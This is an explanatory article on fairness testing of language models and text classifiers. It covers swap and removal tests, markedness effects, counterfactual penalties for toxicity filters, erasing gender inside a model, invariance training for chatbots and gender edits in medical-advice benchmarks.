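Srinivasan and Abdel report even higher fault rates, 0.73 on GPT-4 and 0.69 on LLaMA 3. On the same models, a template-based method scored 0.54 and 0.51, and ASTRAEA, an older tool that generates sentences from a grammar, scored 0.39 and 0.36. Srinivasan and Abdel treat the higher rates as a sign of a better test, but more varied prompts could raise the fault rate either by finding more real faults or by producing more false alarms.

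A few details make the comparison harder to interpret. *GenFair* generated about 37,000 cases, but the experiment used the first 7,000 instead of a random sample. The paper gives conflicting temperature settings, and it defines one relation as substitution but later discusses it as a change in word position. It is unclear how these problems affect the rates.

All these figures are flip rates, so even a fault rate of 0.73 could occur with no average difference between groups. To find out which group the model treats worse, a tester would have to record the direction of each change.

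### A lawyer, an artist and a chatbot

*Metamorphic Testing for Fairness Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives one pair of replies as an example of a fairness violation. GPT-4 was asked whether being a lawyer, Hispanic and widowed had changed "your perspective on life". It answered that such a person may have a distinctive outlook, shaped by culture, work and loss. When "lawyer" was changed to "artist", GPT-4 replied that it was an AI assistant without personal experiences and offered to help with something else.

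The tone probably did change, so the classifier may have worked correctly. But it's hard to see any unfairness. Both questions mention a Hispanic widowed person, so the pair can't show bias about ethnicity or marital status. The changed attribute was occupation, which discrimination law doesn't usually protect. "Artist" also isn't the negation of "lawyer", since the paper's list includes teachers, engineers and doctors too.

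Neither reply treats anyone badly. The question addresses the chatbot as "you", and GPT-4 answered as a chatbot in one reply and as if it were a person in the other. The first reply is arguably more accurate, and the second is more useful if the user was really talking about a person.

The published pair of replies would be evidence of bias if GPT-4 regularly answered lawyers and refused artists. A tester could check by asking each question 50 times and counting the replies that include a statement that GPT-4 is an AI. If there were about 25 for each occupation, the difference in the published pair would be due to chance. If there were 5 for lawyers and 45 for artists, GPT-4 would be giving artists less help.

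The same ambiguity could affect much of the data, because all five templates that the paper prints address the chatbot as if it had a life of its own. One, for example, asks how it balances its occupation, religion and marital status. Small changes in wording might lead a model to explain that it is an AI instead of playing along. This template also suggests a reason other than bias for the high count under total removal. Without the three attributes, the chatbot has nothing left to balance, so a sensible reply is bound to be different.

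### When should the tone stay the same?

The case for equality is strongest when the model is making a decision that the attribute should not affect. For example, the assessment of a loan application shouldn't depend on whether the applicant is male or female. Even there, tone is a poor measure of equal treatment, because a model could approve the man and refuse the woman in equally courteous letters, and a classifier might label both as positive.

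In conversation, using the same tone for everyone is often undesirable. The attribute lists in these papers include "widowed" and "unemployed". If a widowed person asks how to cope with daily life, a good reply will probably be gentler than the reply to a married person or to someone who doesn't mention their marital status. A model that replied to all three with equal cheerfulness would pass the test but be worse to talk to.

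The job description for a "female software engineer" is a less obvious case. The duties and required skills should be the same as in the version without "female". But a careful assistant might add that employers in many countries can't advertise for one sex only, which could change the tone. The removal test would then count a warning about discrimination as a fault.

Some questions are about a particular group, so the content of a correct answer depends on the group. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* includes a prompt about the contributions of African-American scientists to modern physics. If a tester replaces "African-American" with "Asian", an accurate answer has to name different people. The new answer could still be equally positive, so comparing the sentiment of the two answers is more defensible than comparing their content.

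Given these cases, a tester might sort the prompts before the test by whether a good answer would use the attribute. *Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness as the absence of "unjustified bias", which allows differences that have a good reason. If the attribute is irrelevant, the tester can require the same decision or advice. If it's relevant, the tester can require answers of equal quality, for example equally accurate and respectful, and let the tone vary.

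An answer can be biased even when the protected attribute is relevant to the question. An answer about the elderly teacher could mention poor eyesight or unfamiliar software, or it could assume that older people can't learn. Both might sound negative, so telling them apart requires judging their content. *Meta-Fair* uses language models for part of this task, checking the replies for inconsistencies. This is more flexible than comparing two emotion labels, though the models may have biases of their own.

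### Using the tests for screening

The main argument for these tests is that they take little work. Terragni points out that a single relation can check millions of inputs without anyone labelling a correct answer. Sending matched testers to banks takes weeks of work for a hundred visits, whereas a script can run thousands of prompt pairs through a model and pick out the ones someone should read.

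Screening can tolerate a fair number of false alarms. Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. False alarms most often came from edits that changed the input too much or too little for the expected result to hold. Their tests covered tasks such as question answering and sentiment analysis, where the right answer is often clear. The share of real faults could easily be lower for bias tests based on tone. A team could estimate it by reading a random sample of 100 flagged pairs before deciding what to do about the rest.

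Deciding which relations to run first is harder, because fault counts include false alarms. *Efficient Fairness Testing in Large Language Models* ranks relations mainly by how much the edited prompt differs from the original, on the assumption that bigger differences reveal more faults. On GPT-4, this order found the first fault with about 16% fewer test cases than a random order. But a bigger edit also gives the model more legitimate reasons to reply differently. A team that wants to find bias quickly would do better to rank relations by the share of faults that a human reader confirms.

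Terragni also recommends rerunning the same tests whenever the model or the prompt changes, to see if the failure rate shifts. This use is less sensitive to background noise. Suppose paraphrasing changes the tone in 43% of cases both before and after an update, while the rate for swapping "male" for "female" rises from 45% to 60%. The team still wouldn't know whether the new differences were unfair or which sex they favoured, but it would have a good reason to look at those replies before releasing the update.

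## Why writing "White" differs from leaving race out

Journalists may call a woman who runs a company a "female CEO", but they usually call a man in the same job just a "CEO". Linguists call this asymmetry markedness. "Female CEO" is the marked form because an extra word signals the sex, and "CEO" is the unmarked form. Many readers will assume an unmarked CEO is a man, which makes men the default group.

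The idea of markedness began with speech sounds. According to Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, the linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy applied it to pairs of sounds in which one has a feature that the other lacks, such as the voicing in "b" but not "p". Roman Jakobson extended it to word meanings, with "lioness" as the marked counterpart of "lion", and Joseph Greenberg explained it by how often speakers use each form. Linda Waugh applied it to social categories in 1982. According to Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, she observed that American texts typically refer to white people without mentioning race but often mention the race of people who aren't white.

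A tester who swaps "a Black CEO" for "a White CEO" changes the CEO's race and also introduces a phrase that people seldom write.

### Sentences that models misread as negative

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, examined how this mismatch might affect swap tests. They filled sentence templates with terms for six groups (African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and white) and had language models label each sentence negative, neutral or positive. The correct label depends only on the template, so a model that treats the groups alike should make the same errors for all of them.

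The templates came from three datasets. One includes sentences about culture and identity, such as the positive "It was a splendid show of [race] heritage". Another consists of neutral job descriptions, such as one explaining what a cartoonist does, with a race inserted before "cartoonist". The third has short statements about a person of a given race, some flattering and some not.

For each of six groups, Kohankhaki and colleagues calculated how often a model labelled a positive or neutral sentence negative, then subtracted the average rate across the groups. A difference above zero means the model makes this error more often for that group than for the groups on average. They did the same for sentences wrongly labelled positive.

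Models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families did the task after extra training on about 12,000 labelled sentences. On the dataset with the heritage sentence, most of them wrongly labelled sentences about white people as negative significantly more often than average, and all of them wrongly labelled such sentences as positive less often than average. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern.

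The extra training doesn't seem to cause this pattern. Six models that received only a prompt, including Gemma and Qwen-2.5, mostly showed the same pattern, though with more noise. The pattern also appeared for "heterosexual" and, somewhat less reliably, for "male".

Newer models had smaller gaps on one measure. Kohankhaki and colleagues subtracted each model's lowest group gap from its highest and averaged the result over the three datasets. For wrongly negative labels, the average was 20.7 percentage points for Llama-2-13B and 2.0 for Llama-3-8B. The researchers suggest that newer models may be less affected by the problem.

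The other figures only partly support this. Mistral-7B, also a newer model, had a span of 0.032 for wrongly negative labels but 0.141 for wrongly positive ones, almost the same as Llama-2-13B's 0.143. The older, tiny OPT-125M had a span of 0.039 for wrongly negative labels. Llama-3-8B also got 82% of labels right on the heritage dataset, against 65% for Llama-2-13B, and a model that makes fewer errors has less room for differences in errors. The span isn't specific to white people either. The white group was at one end of it in 58% of cases for wrongly negative labels and in every case for wrongly positive ones.

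### Three explanations for one gap

Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that the models are biased against white people. They conjecture that the apparent bias comes from markedness in the training text. Writers rarely state that someone is white, so sentences that do are unusual, and models may handle them less reliably.

The study doesn't test this conjecture directly. Every sentence in it names a race, although the original job descriptions named none, so it measures differences between stated groups but not removal gaps. Without results for the unmarked sentences, we can't tell whether "White" lowers the labels or the other terms raise them. Articles about, say, the first Hispanic cartoonist at a newspaper are often celebratory, which might lead a model to label a neutral description of a Hispanic cartoonist's job as positive. The model would then make more mistakes about Hispanic cartoonists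 than about white ones.

"White" could also have a negative effect because phrases like "White heritage" often occur in writing about white nationalism, and a model may have learned to associate them with hostility. "A White cartoonist" is an odd phrase too, but it doesn't have that association. With the job descriptions, only the RoBERTa and Llama-2 models labelled sentences about white people negative at clearly elevated rates, which fits this explanation better than one based on rarity. But all the models labelled the job descriptions of white people positive less often than average, so associations with white nationalism can't easily explain the whole pattern.

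An older result is equally ambiguous. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes that OpenAI's GPT-3 generally produced less positive text about people described as white than about people of other races, including Black people. GPT-3's developers suggested that text with no stated race better represented how positively the model wrote about white people. That would follow if GPT-3 treated people as white when no race was stated, but their suggestion doesn't establish that it did.

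The published paper proposes comparing "a CEO" with "a White CEO", which would measure the removal gap. To find the cause of that gap, a tester should also include a word that is unrelated to race but just as unusual in that position. "Left-handed" might do for the cartoonist, and the tester can check how unusual it is from the probability the model assigns to the phrase. The table gives invented rates of wrongly negative labels under each explanation.

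| Cause of the gap | Race left out | White | Hispanic | Unusual word unrelated to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual wording | 10% | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Hostile associations of "White" | 10% | 20% | 13% | 10% |
| "Hispanic" makes text sound positive | 20% | 20% | 13% | 20% |

All three explanations produce the same swap gap of 7 points between "White" and "Hispanic". Only the added conditions separate them.

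Even a clear result for unusual wording wouldn't prove that the training text caused it. Kohankhaki and colleagues say that showing this would probably require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group consistently, then running the same templates. They left that for future work because of the cost. The comparison would also need a second model trained on the unedited text. The models might not have to be large, since the effect appears in a 125-million-parameter version of RoBERTa.

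### Evidence about the default group

Researchers can measure markedness more directly with CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Wolfe and Caliskan had it score photographs of faces against "a photo of a person" and captions that named a race or ethnicity. It ranked the "person" caption highest for 47.9% of white faces, but for 5.0% or less of Black, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Indian and Latino faces. Age had a similar effect. When the other captions named age ranges, CLIP ranked the "person" caption highest for 59.0% of people in their thirties and 6.7% of people over 70.

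Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, repeated the comparison on three collections of faces, one of them computer-generated. CLIP matched 33% to 54% of white faces more closely to "a photo of a person" than to a caption with the person's race, compared with no more than about 4% of Black or Asian faces. White is therefore by far the least marked of the three, although "white person" was still the closer match for roughly half of white faces or more.

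The results for sex are less consistent. Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP left men unmarked more often than women (26.7% against 15.2%). Hausladen and colleagues found a similar difference in one collection, none in another, and the reverse in the computer-generated faces.

There is better evidence of a male default in text. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. In embeddings from more than 630 billion words of web text, words such as "person" and "somebody" were closer to words for men than to words for women, a medium-sized difference by the usual standards in psychology.

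Bailey and colleagues also found that words for women were closer to words for traits that raters considered typical of women, such as "gentle", than to words for traits they considered typical of men. Words for men were about equally close to both. If a language model has learned this pattern, adding "female" to a prompt will narrow the range of traits it predicts, while adding "male" will hardly change it.

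*Marked Personas* shows what such narrowing can look like. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 short self-descriptions by imagined people of various races and genders. They then looked for words significantly more common in descriptions of each marked group than in descriptions of white people, men, or both. In GPT-4's self-descriptions, an Asian woman has almond-shaped eyes that convey "quiet strength" and a petite frame that lets her avoid attention. A white man mostly mentions his blue eyes and pale skin that burns in the sun.

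However, the prompts did say "White" and "man". Cheng and colleagues chose these as the defaults based on earlier research, so their method compares named groups and doesn't test whom the models describe when the prompt names no group. If the prompts had left out race, the descriptions might well not have mentioned pale skin.

*Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) did include an unlabelled condition. Several commercial image generators use a language model to rewrite the user's prompt before they draw anything. The researchers submitted 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with no country, and then again for 31 combinations of a place and a language. They measured how far the rewritten prompts for each place differed in meaning from those with no country. Prompts that specified the United States differed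 least. A system that draws an American living room when the user mentions no country would produce this result.

Urman and colleagues point out that the distances don't measure unfairness, because a living room in Italy should look different from a generic one. Some of the distance may also come from language, since the Italian prompts were in Italian and the prompts with no country were in English. But language can't explain why the United States was closer to the baseline than Britain or Australia, whose prompts were also in English.

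### What recent models assume

Image generators give the clearest evidence of a racial default. For *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 pictures with Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using prompts such as "a person" and "someone". More than 96% of the people in each model's pictures were white. Gemini produced mostly women and GPT mostly men, so a tester who assumed that "person" means "man" would be wrong about Gemini.

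Language models that rate text have a less extreme default. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 open-weight models to rate how polite, intimate or offensive texts were, and compared the answers with ratings by people of different backgrounds. With no demographic details in the prompt, the models agreed best with white, college-educated raters, and about equally well with men and women. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was higher with white raters than with Black raters by 0.089 for models with only basic training, and by 0.047 for models trained to follow instructions. This doesn't necessarily mean the models assume a white reader, since they could have learned ratings that happen to resemble white people's.

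Telling a model to take a particular group's view didn't reliably bring its ratings closer to that group's. In the instruction-tuned models, adding a demographic profile moved the ratings towards those of majority groups and away from those of the minority groups named in the profiles.

One of their examples, a Reddit comment with swearing about laws on women's bodies, shows both removal and swap gaps. With the five possible ratings scaled from 0 (not offensive at all) to 1 (very offensive), Llama 70B's average rating was about 0.62 with no profile, 0.36 when it rated as a man and 0.05 when it rated as a woman. The removal gaps are −0.26 for the man and −0.57 for the woman, and the swap gap, woman minus man, is −0.31. Stating either sex lowered the rating, so the rating with no profile can't be an average of the other two. The men and women who rated the comment both averaged 0.375, although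 there were only four of each.

A model's default may also depend on whether the prompt looks like a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) reports that models use "he" less and singular "they" more when prompts resemble a bias benchmark or draw attention to gender. An audit could therefore find a weaker male default than users see in ordinary use. *DAIQ* (2025) found that models also infer users' demographic attributes from questions that state none, at a steady rate across repeated runs. Deleting a demographic term does not prevent such inferences.

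### Deleting "White" and deleting "Black"

When a model treats unlabelled people as white, changing "a White applicant" to "an applicant" makes the wording more ordinary but doesn't change the applicant's implied race. Changing "a Black applicant" to "an applicant" changes both, so the two deletions are not equivalent.

Suppose two loan scorers treat applicants whose race isn't stated as white. Both take 0.08 off the score for the unusual phrase "a White applicant" and 0.02 for the more familiar "a Black applicant". One has no racial bias, while the other takes off a further 0.06 if the applicant is Black.

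| Scorer | Race left out | White | Black | Removal gap, White | Removal gap, Black | Swap gap, Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racial bias | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | −0.08 | −0.02 | +0.06 |
| Biased against Black applicants | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0 |

The scorer with no racial bias fails the swap test and appears to favour Black applicants. The biased scorer passes because the penalty for the odd phrase "a White applicant" cancels the penalty for being Black. If loan officers mention race only when an applicant isn't white, as is usual, the biased scorer will give white applicants 0.60 and Black applicants 0.52.

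Treating the unlabelled version as the white one would reveal the bias here, but only because both scorers score unlabelled applicants as white. Kohankhaki and colleagues warn that unlabelled text probably represents a mixture of groups, and that finding out which group a model treats as the default takes detailed knowledge of its training data. If the model averages over the groups instead, deleting "White" also changes the applicant's implied race, by an amount that depends on how much weight each group gets.

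A tester can reduce the difference in wording by stating race where people normally state it for everyone. "Race: White" is an ordinary entry on a form, unlike "a White applicant" in a sentence. Kohankhaki and colleagues recommend taking race from records or from what people report about themselves. They note that two earlier studies that identified groups in such ways didn't find the odd pattern for white people. But one of those studies tested software that reads chest X-rays, so its inputs contained no wording that could have been unusual.

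## Toxicity filters: blanking, swapping and erasing identity terms

Websites with busy comment sections often find abusive comments using software that gives each comment a toxicity score, an estimate of the probability that people would find it toxic. In 2018, Dixon and colleagues showed that one such filter wrongly flagged many harmless comments containing words like "gay". Those words appeared unusually often in the toxic comments it was trained on, so the words themselves raised a comment's score. A filter like this can hide a comment just because its writer mentions being gay.

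Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that their filter scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, a swap gap of 0.96. They then tried several ways to close such gaps and compared how each affected the filter's accuracy.

### One gap, many swaps

Garg and colleagues call their measure the counterfactual token fairness gap, where a token is a word or a piece of one. They replace an identity term in a comment with each of the other terms on a list, and average the absolute changes in score. If *f*(*x*) is the score of comment *x*, and *x*′ is a swapped version,

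gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all swapped versions.

With only the five sentences in the table below, the gap for "Some people are gay" under ordinary training is (0.96 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.94) / 4 = 0.78. The gap uses absolute values, so it doesn't show which group the filter treats worse.

| Toxicity score for "Some people are ..." | gay | straight | Jewish | Muslim | Christian |
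|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Blanking | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| Swapped copies | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Penalty | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blanking replaces every identity term on the list with the same special token. It is a form of blinding, a remedy that developers also apply to systems that make decisions about people.

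The swapped-copies method keeps the original comments in the training data and adds copies with the identity terms swapped. If people labelled a comment about gay people harmless, the filter is also trained on a copy about Muslims with the same label.

The penalty method changes what the filter is trained to minimise. For each comment, training draws one random swap and adds a cost for scoring the two versions differently:

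total loss = prediction error + *λ* × |*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)|.

Here *g* is the filter's score before it becomes a probability, and *λ* sets the weight given to equality relative to accuracy. The penalty row above uses *λ* = 5, the highest value Garg and colleagues tried.

They trained small neural networks on Wikipedia comments, from a set of 160,000, using 35 identity terms. They held out 12 other single-word terms to test whether each remedy worked on words it hadn't covered. The next table gives average gaps for short harmless comments from another forum. It also gives the average difference in the filter's accuracy between pairs of groups mentioned in the comments.

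| Method | Gap, listed terms | Gap, terms kept back | Difference in harmless comments passed | Difference in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Blanking | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Swapped copies | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Penalty, *λ* = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Blanking and the penalty nearly eliminated the gap for the listed terms, but neither reduced it much for the held-out terms. "Christian" was one of the held-out terms, and with blanking, the difference between the Muslim and Christian sentences grew slightly, from 0.42 to 0.45.

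Overall accuracy barely changed. On a general test set, every method scored between 0.962 and 0.964 on a standard measure of how well a filter ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. But among comments that mention an identity group, the filters with smaller gaps let through more of the harmless comments and missed more of the toxic ones.

The last column of the table also got worse under blanking and the penalty. This can happen because real comments about different groups differ in more than one word. A filter can score every swapped pair identically and still be better at recognising the kind of abuse one group usually receives.

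### A zero gap with every sentence flagged

Unlike removal, blanking hides which group a comment mentions but still reveals that it mentions one. Blanking therefore guarantees a swap gap of zero for the listed terms but does not address a mention effect.

The scores suggest that the mention effect was large. At the 0.5 threshold Garg and colleagues used, the blanked filter flags "Some people are gay" and now also flags "Some people are straight". The blank token alone scores 0.54, probably because it stands in for all 35 terms and picks up the bad associations of those that appear most often in abuse. The penalty also made the filter treat the terms nearly alike, but with it a single identity word scored only 0.12 on average.

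The two filters would score almost the same on a swap test. A removal test would distinguish them, but deleting the identity term leaves "Some people are", which isn't a sentence, so "Some people are tall" might be a better comparison.

A filter can also reach a zero gap by giving every comment the same score. Zeng, Hedgecock and colleagues, four students at Carleton College, repeated the experiment in *Replication of “Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness”* and saw the same general trends as the original. But with a strong penalty, their filter reached a near-zero gap by calling most comments harmless. They evaluated it on a different set of comments because the original set was private, which may explain why the penalty hurt performance so much more than in the original. Reports of a small gap should also include how much abuse the filter still catches.

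### When the two versions deserve different scores

Some swaps change whether a sentence is an insult. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult, while "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. A filter that has to score both sentences alike must either let the insult through or flag the harmless version, so equal scores could hurt the more vulnerable group.

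Harmless comments can be asymmetric too. Swapping the colour in "black power" produces "white power", a white supremacist slogan.

Garg and colleagues deal with most of this by measuring the gap on comments that people had judged harmless. If a comment is toxic only because it applies a stereotype to one group, most swaps will break the stereotype and make the comment harmless, so the scores should differ. A harmless comment should stay harmless under most swaps, except the few that happen to create a stereotype.

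They also tried applying the penalty only to harmless comments during training, so that the filter could still treat toxic ones differently. The gap on toxic comments fell anyway, from 0.241 to 0.029, because the penalty had pushed the network's internal representations of the identity words so close together that the network could hardly distinguish the words in any comment.

Asymmetry accounts for part of the abuse that the filters missed. Garg and colleagues found 83 test comments with identity terms that the ordinary filter classified correctly and the filter with the strongest penalty got wrong. One of the researchers judged 27 of them to be asymmetric. The researchers call this a large part of the loss, but asymmetry doesn't explain the other 56 errors, about two thirds of the total.

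Other swaps simply make no sense. Zeng and colleagues point out that the method can turn a "black car" into a "transgender car".

A swap can also read well but compare the wrong things. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four bias benchmarks built from contrasting sentences, and warned that some pairs contrast groups that aren't comparable. Garg and colleagues' list has the same problem, because it lets any term replace any other. One of their examples changes "Asian" to "American", although many people are both. The list also allows "gay" to replace "Muslim", but a difference in scores could then reflect how the filter handles the topics of sexuality and religion as much as how it treats either group. Reporting the gaps separately for religion, sexual orientation and so on would avoid this. In the five sentences above, the ordinary filter's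 largest gap between religions is 0.42, less than half its gap between "gay" and "straight".

### "Make this not about Muslims"

Real comments often refer to a group several times, and sometimes only by implication. Deleting the identity terms on a list leaves gibberish or fails to remove the reference. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues, 2022) instead used a language model to rewrite whole comments. The researchers gave LaMDA, a Google chatbot model, a harmless comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA returned up to 16 rewrites, and software chose the one closest to the original among those that no longer seemed to mention the group.

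Three of the researchers then checked whether each rewrite was fluent, whether it still referred to the group, even indirectly, and whether it deserved the same toxicity label as the original. They also rated from 0 to 4 how much of the meaning survived, and accepted rewrites that scored at least 2 and passed the other checks.

Their guidelines illustrate the scale with a question about opening a meeting with a Muslim prayer to Allah. A version with "a prayer" scores 4 because it removes only the reference to Islam. A version with a "Christian prayer to God" scores 3. One with a "brief political statement" scores 2 because it changes what the question is about, and a line about the banks of the Seine scores 0.

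The first of these rewrites is a removal and the second is a swap, but both count as good. The instruction works like an explicit negation, since it rules out a subject for the comment without specifying a replacement. In one case, LaMDA changed "transgender" to "left-handed". In another, it turned a comment about Muslim women and headscarves into one about Jewish men and yarmulkes, which changed the sex as well as the religion. An average over all the accepted rewrites therefore mixes several kinds of comparison.

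For 200 comments that mentioned Islam, the raters accepted 33% of the versions that deleted listed words and 84.5% of the versions that replaced them with Christian terms. LaMDA rewrote 191 of the comments, and the raters accepted 62.3% of those rewrites. Deletion mostly failed because it left broken sentences, but when it worked, the result always scored 4 for meaning.

Word swaps worked less well on other topics. In a small sample of comments about transgender people, more than half of the swapped versions still referred to the topic. Writers seldom specify that athletes are cisgender (not transgender) unless transgender athletes are already under discussion, so "cisgender athletes" still suggests that topic. This is another example of markedness, and it means swapping in the majority term may not remove the minority group from the text.

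Fryer and colleagues ran the accepted rewrites through Perspective, a toxicity filter from Google. On average, the score fell by 0.17 after deletion, by 0.15 after a LaMDA rewrite and by 0.08 after a swap to Christian terms. The originals were harmless, so the filter had been scoring them too high.

If the first figure (0.17) is a removal gap and the last (0.08) is a swap gap, Christian terms would also raise the score, by about 0.17 − 0.08 = 0.09. A test that only swapped religions would miss this increase. Fryer and colleagues also suspect that Perspective may score references to any religion as somewhat toxic.

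However, the averages come from different sets of comments because each method failed on different ones. Deletion succeeded mainly on easy cases, such as "The Muslim woman", where the term is just an adjective. Word swaps also succeeded on nearly all of those, so the two methods can be compared fairly on about 65 comments.

### Erasing or flipping gender inside a model

Researchers can also leave the words unchanged and edit the numbers that a model computes from them. A language model encodes a text as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. If biographies of men and women tend to lie at different positions along some direction in that space, another program can use a biography's position to predict the subject's gender.

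In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) tried two main kinds of edit on short biographies from the web. Erasure, the counterpart of removal, shifts the points that represent the biographies as little as possible until no linear classifier can guess the gender better than by always naming the more common one. Flipping, the counterpart of a swap, moves the points for men's biographies until their average and spread match those for women's, or the reverse.

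To see what each edit changed, they trained another model to turn the edited numbers back into text. Flipping gender mostly worked. After the edit, human annotators read 86 of 100 men's biographies as about women, and 82 of 100 women's biographies as about men.

Erasure didn't make the biographies gender-neutral. Afterwards, annotators read 66 of 100 women's biographies and 64 of 100 men's as being about men, and only a few seemed unclear. The model that writes the text seems to default to male when the numbers no longer indicate a gender. The mix of subjects probably doesn't explain this, since men made up only about 52% of the biographies that the researchers analysed. But an earlier version of the paper, which used student annotators, reports a more even result, with 40% of each set read as male and 44% or 32% as female, depending on the set. Some texts changed gender midway, as in "When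 she is not writing or teaching maths he spends most of her time".

Flipping also changed words unrelated to grammar. When men's biographies became women's, "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" grew more common, and "enterprise", "hardware" and "founding" became rarer. A stronger version of the edit added "nurses" and "parenting" and reduced "engineer" and "developer". In one example, a male doctor certified by the American Board of Pediatrics became a woman certified by an academy of nurse practitioners.

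Some changes arise because turning numbers back into text is imprecise, not because of the gender edit. The rewritten biographies also acquire new dates and universities, and the word lists include obvious noise such as "0560" and "kau". Text recovered from unedited numbers serves as a paraphrase baseline, and a single altered job title means little without that comparison. The lists as a whole are more convincing because so many of the words fit familiar stereotypes.

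Feeding a flipped encoding into a hiring system therefore tests something different from changing "he" to "she". The flipped version resembles a typical woman's biography, including the jobs that women in the data tend to have. If its score falls, the cause could be the gender or the different job. Changing only the pronouns keeps the job fixed, but also leaves any other details that suggest a man.

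### Training a chatbot to ignore race and sex

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) extends the penalty for unequal treatment from filters to chatbots. The study uses 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in "black" and "white" or in "female" and "male". Another language model labelled each pair according to a policy that the researchers had developed with domain experts. It marked 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning that both versions should get the same help, 379 as pairs where the group matters to a correct answer, as in a request for notable female film-makers, and 466 as pairs where either approach is acceptable. These labels identify where equal treatment is appropriate, which Garg and colleagues' restriction to harmless comments did only roughly.

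The researchers trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the better-scoring answers more likely. Ordinary training of this kind made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. This was partly because of the reward model, which scored identical answers higher under the "white" prompt in 69% of comparisons and under the "male" prompt in 74%. It also scored answers slightly higher under the prompt they had been written for, which encourages a chatbot to tailor its answers to the group.

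The closest equivalent to the filter penalty requires the chatbot to give each possible next word the same probability under both prompts. This method did well on multiple-choice tests of bias but poorly on full answers. When asked about the role of a "female change management executive", the chatbot described her as a champion of gender inclusion and credited women with stronger empathy. Its answer for the male version of the prompt contained little of this.

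The method that did best compares the quality of answers instead of their wording. It takes the answers written for the male prompt, changes their gendered words to female ones, and has the reward model score them under the female prompt. Their average score should equal that of the answers written for the female prompt. The method then repeats the check in the other direction. Because both sets of answers are scored under the same prompt, any general tendency to score one prompt higher cancels out.

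This enforces invariance only in the average reward for two named groups. The two groups can still get different advice if the reward model gives both sets of answers the same average score. The answers can also differ in reliability. If answers to women scored 9 half the time and 1 the other half, while answers to men always scored 5, the averages would match.

Mentioning a group can still affect the answers, too. The best method's most common remaining fault was unrequested commentary or disclaimers about the person's group. In one example from the next-word method, a white user who asked how to save money was assured that race had no bearing on saving, and a Black user was told that race didn't determine financial success, though neither had asked about race. The researchers added a group to prompts that originally named none, so they could also have compared the answers with those to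 the unlabelled prompts.

The word swaps cover only two races and two sexes, and they don't change names or other proxies. Even for those groups, the training slowed the growth of bias but didn't stop it. On a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals, the gap ended up much larger than it was before reinforcement learning.

In another experiment, Demir and colleagues also trained the chatbot on prompts where the group matters, without applying the equality requirement to them. The chatbot still used race and sex in its full answers to these prompts, so the requirement didn't spread as it had in the toxicity filter. But with the best method, the chatbot got fewer multiple-choice questions right when the correct answer was to treat the groups differently, and its gap on the yes-or-no decisions was as large as under ordinary training.

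## Medical advice: removing gender, swapping gender and rewording the question

When someone asks a chatbot about a burst eardrum, their sex shouldn't affect the advice, although it might if they ask about abdominal pain. Researchers who test medical models for gender bias therefore usually drop the cases where sex matters medically and edit the patient's gender in the rest.

### Swapping and removing gender in MedPerturb

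In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) both removed and swapped gender in the same cases. They took 50 summaries of cancer patients, each with a message from the patient, and 50 health questions from Reddit. They used Llama-3-8B, a small language model, to write four altered versions of each. One swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, one made the patient sound unsure, and one made the language more colourful, with exclamations and words like "really".

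Four models, including GPT-4, answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should visit a clinic or emergency department, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Three medical students, from a group of 36, answered the same questions about each version. The paper calls the students clinicians. No student saw two versions of the same case, so a difference in the students' answers between versions may only mean that different students answered.

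Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the gender and style edits, taken together, affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one. The students had higher values for nearly every edit and question.

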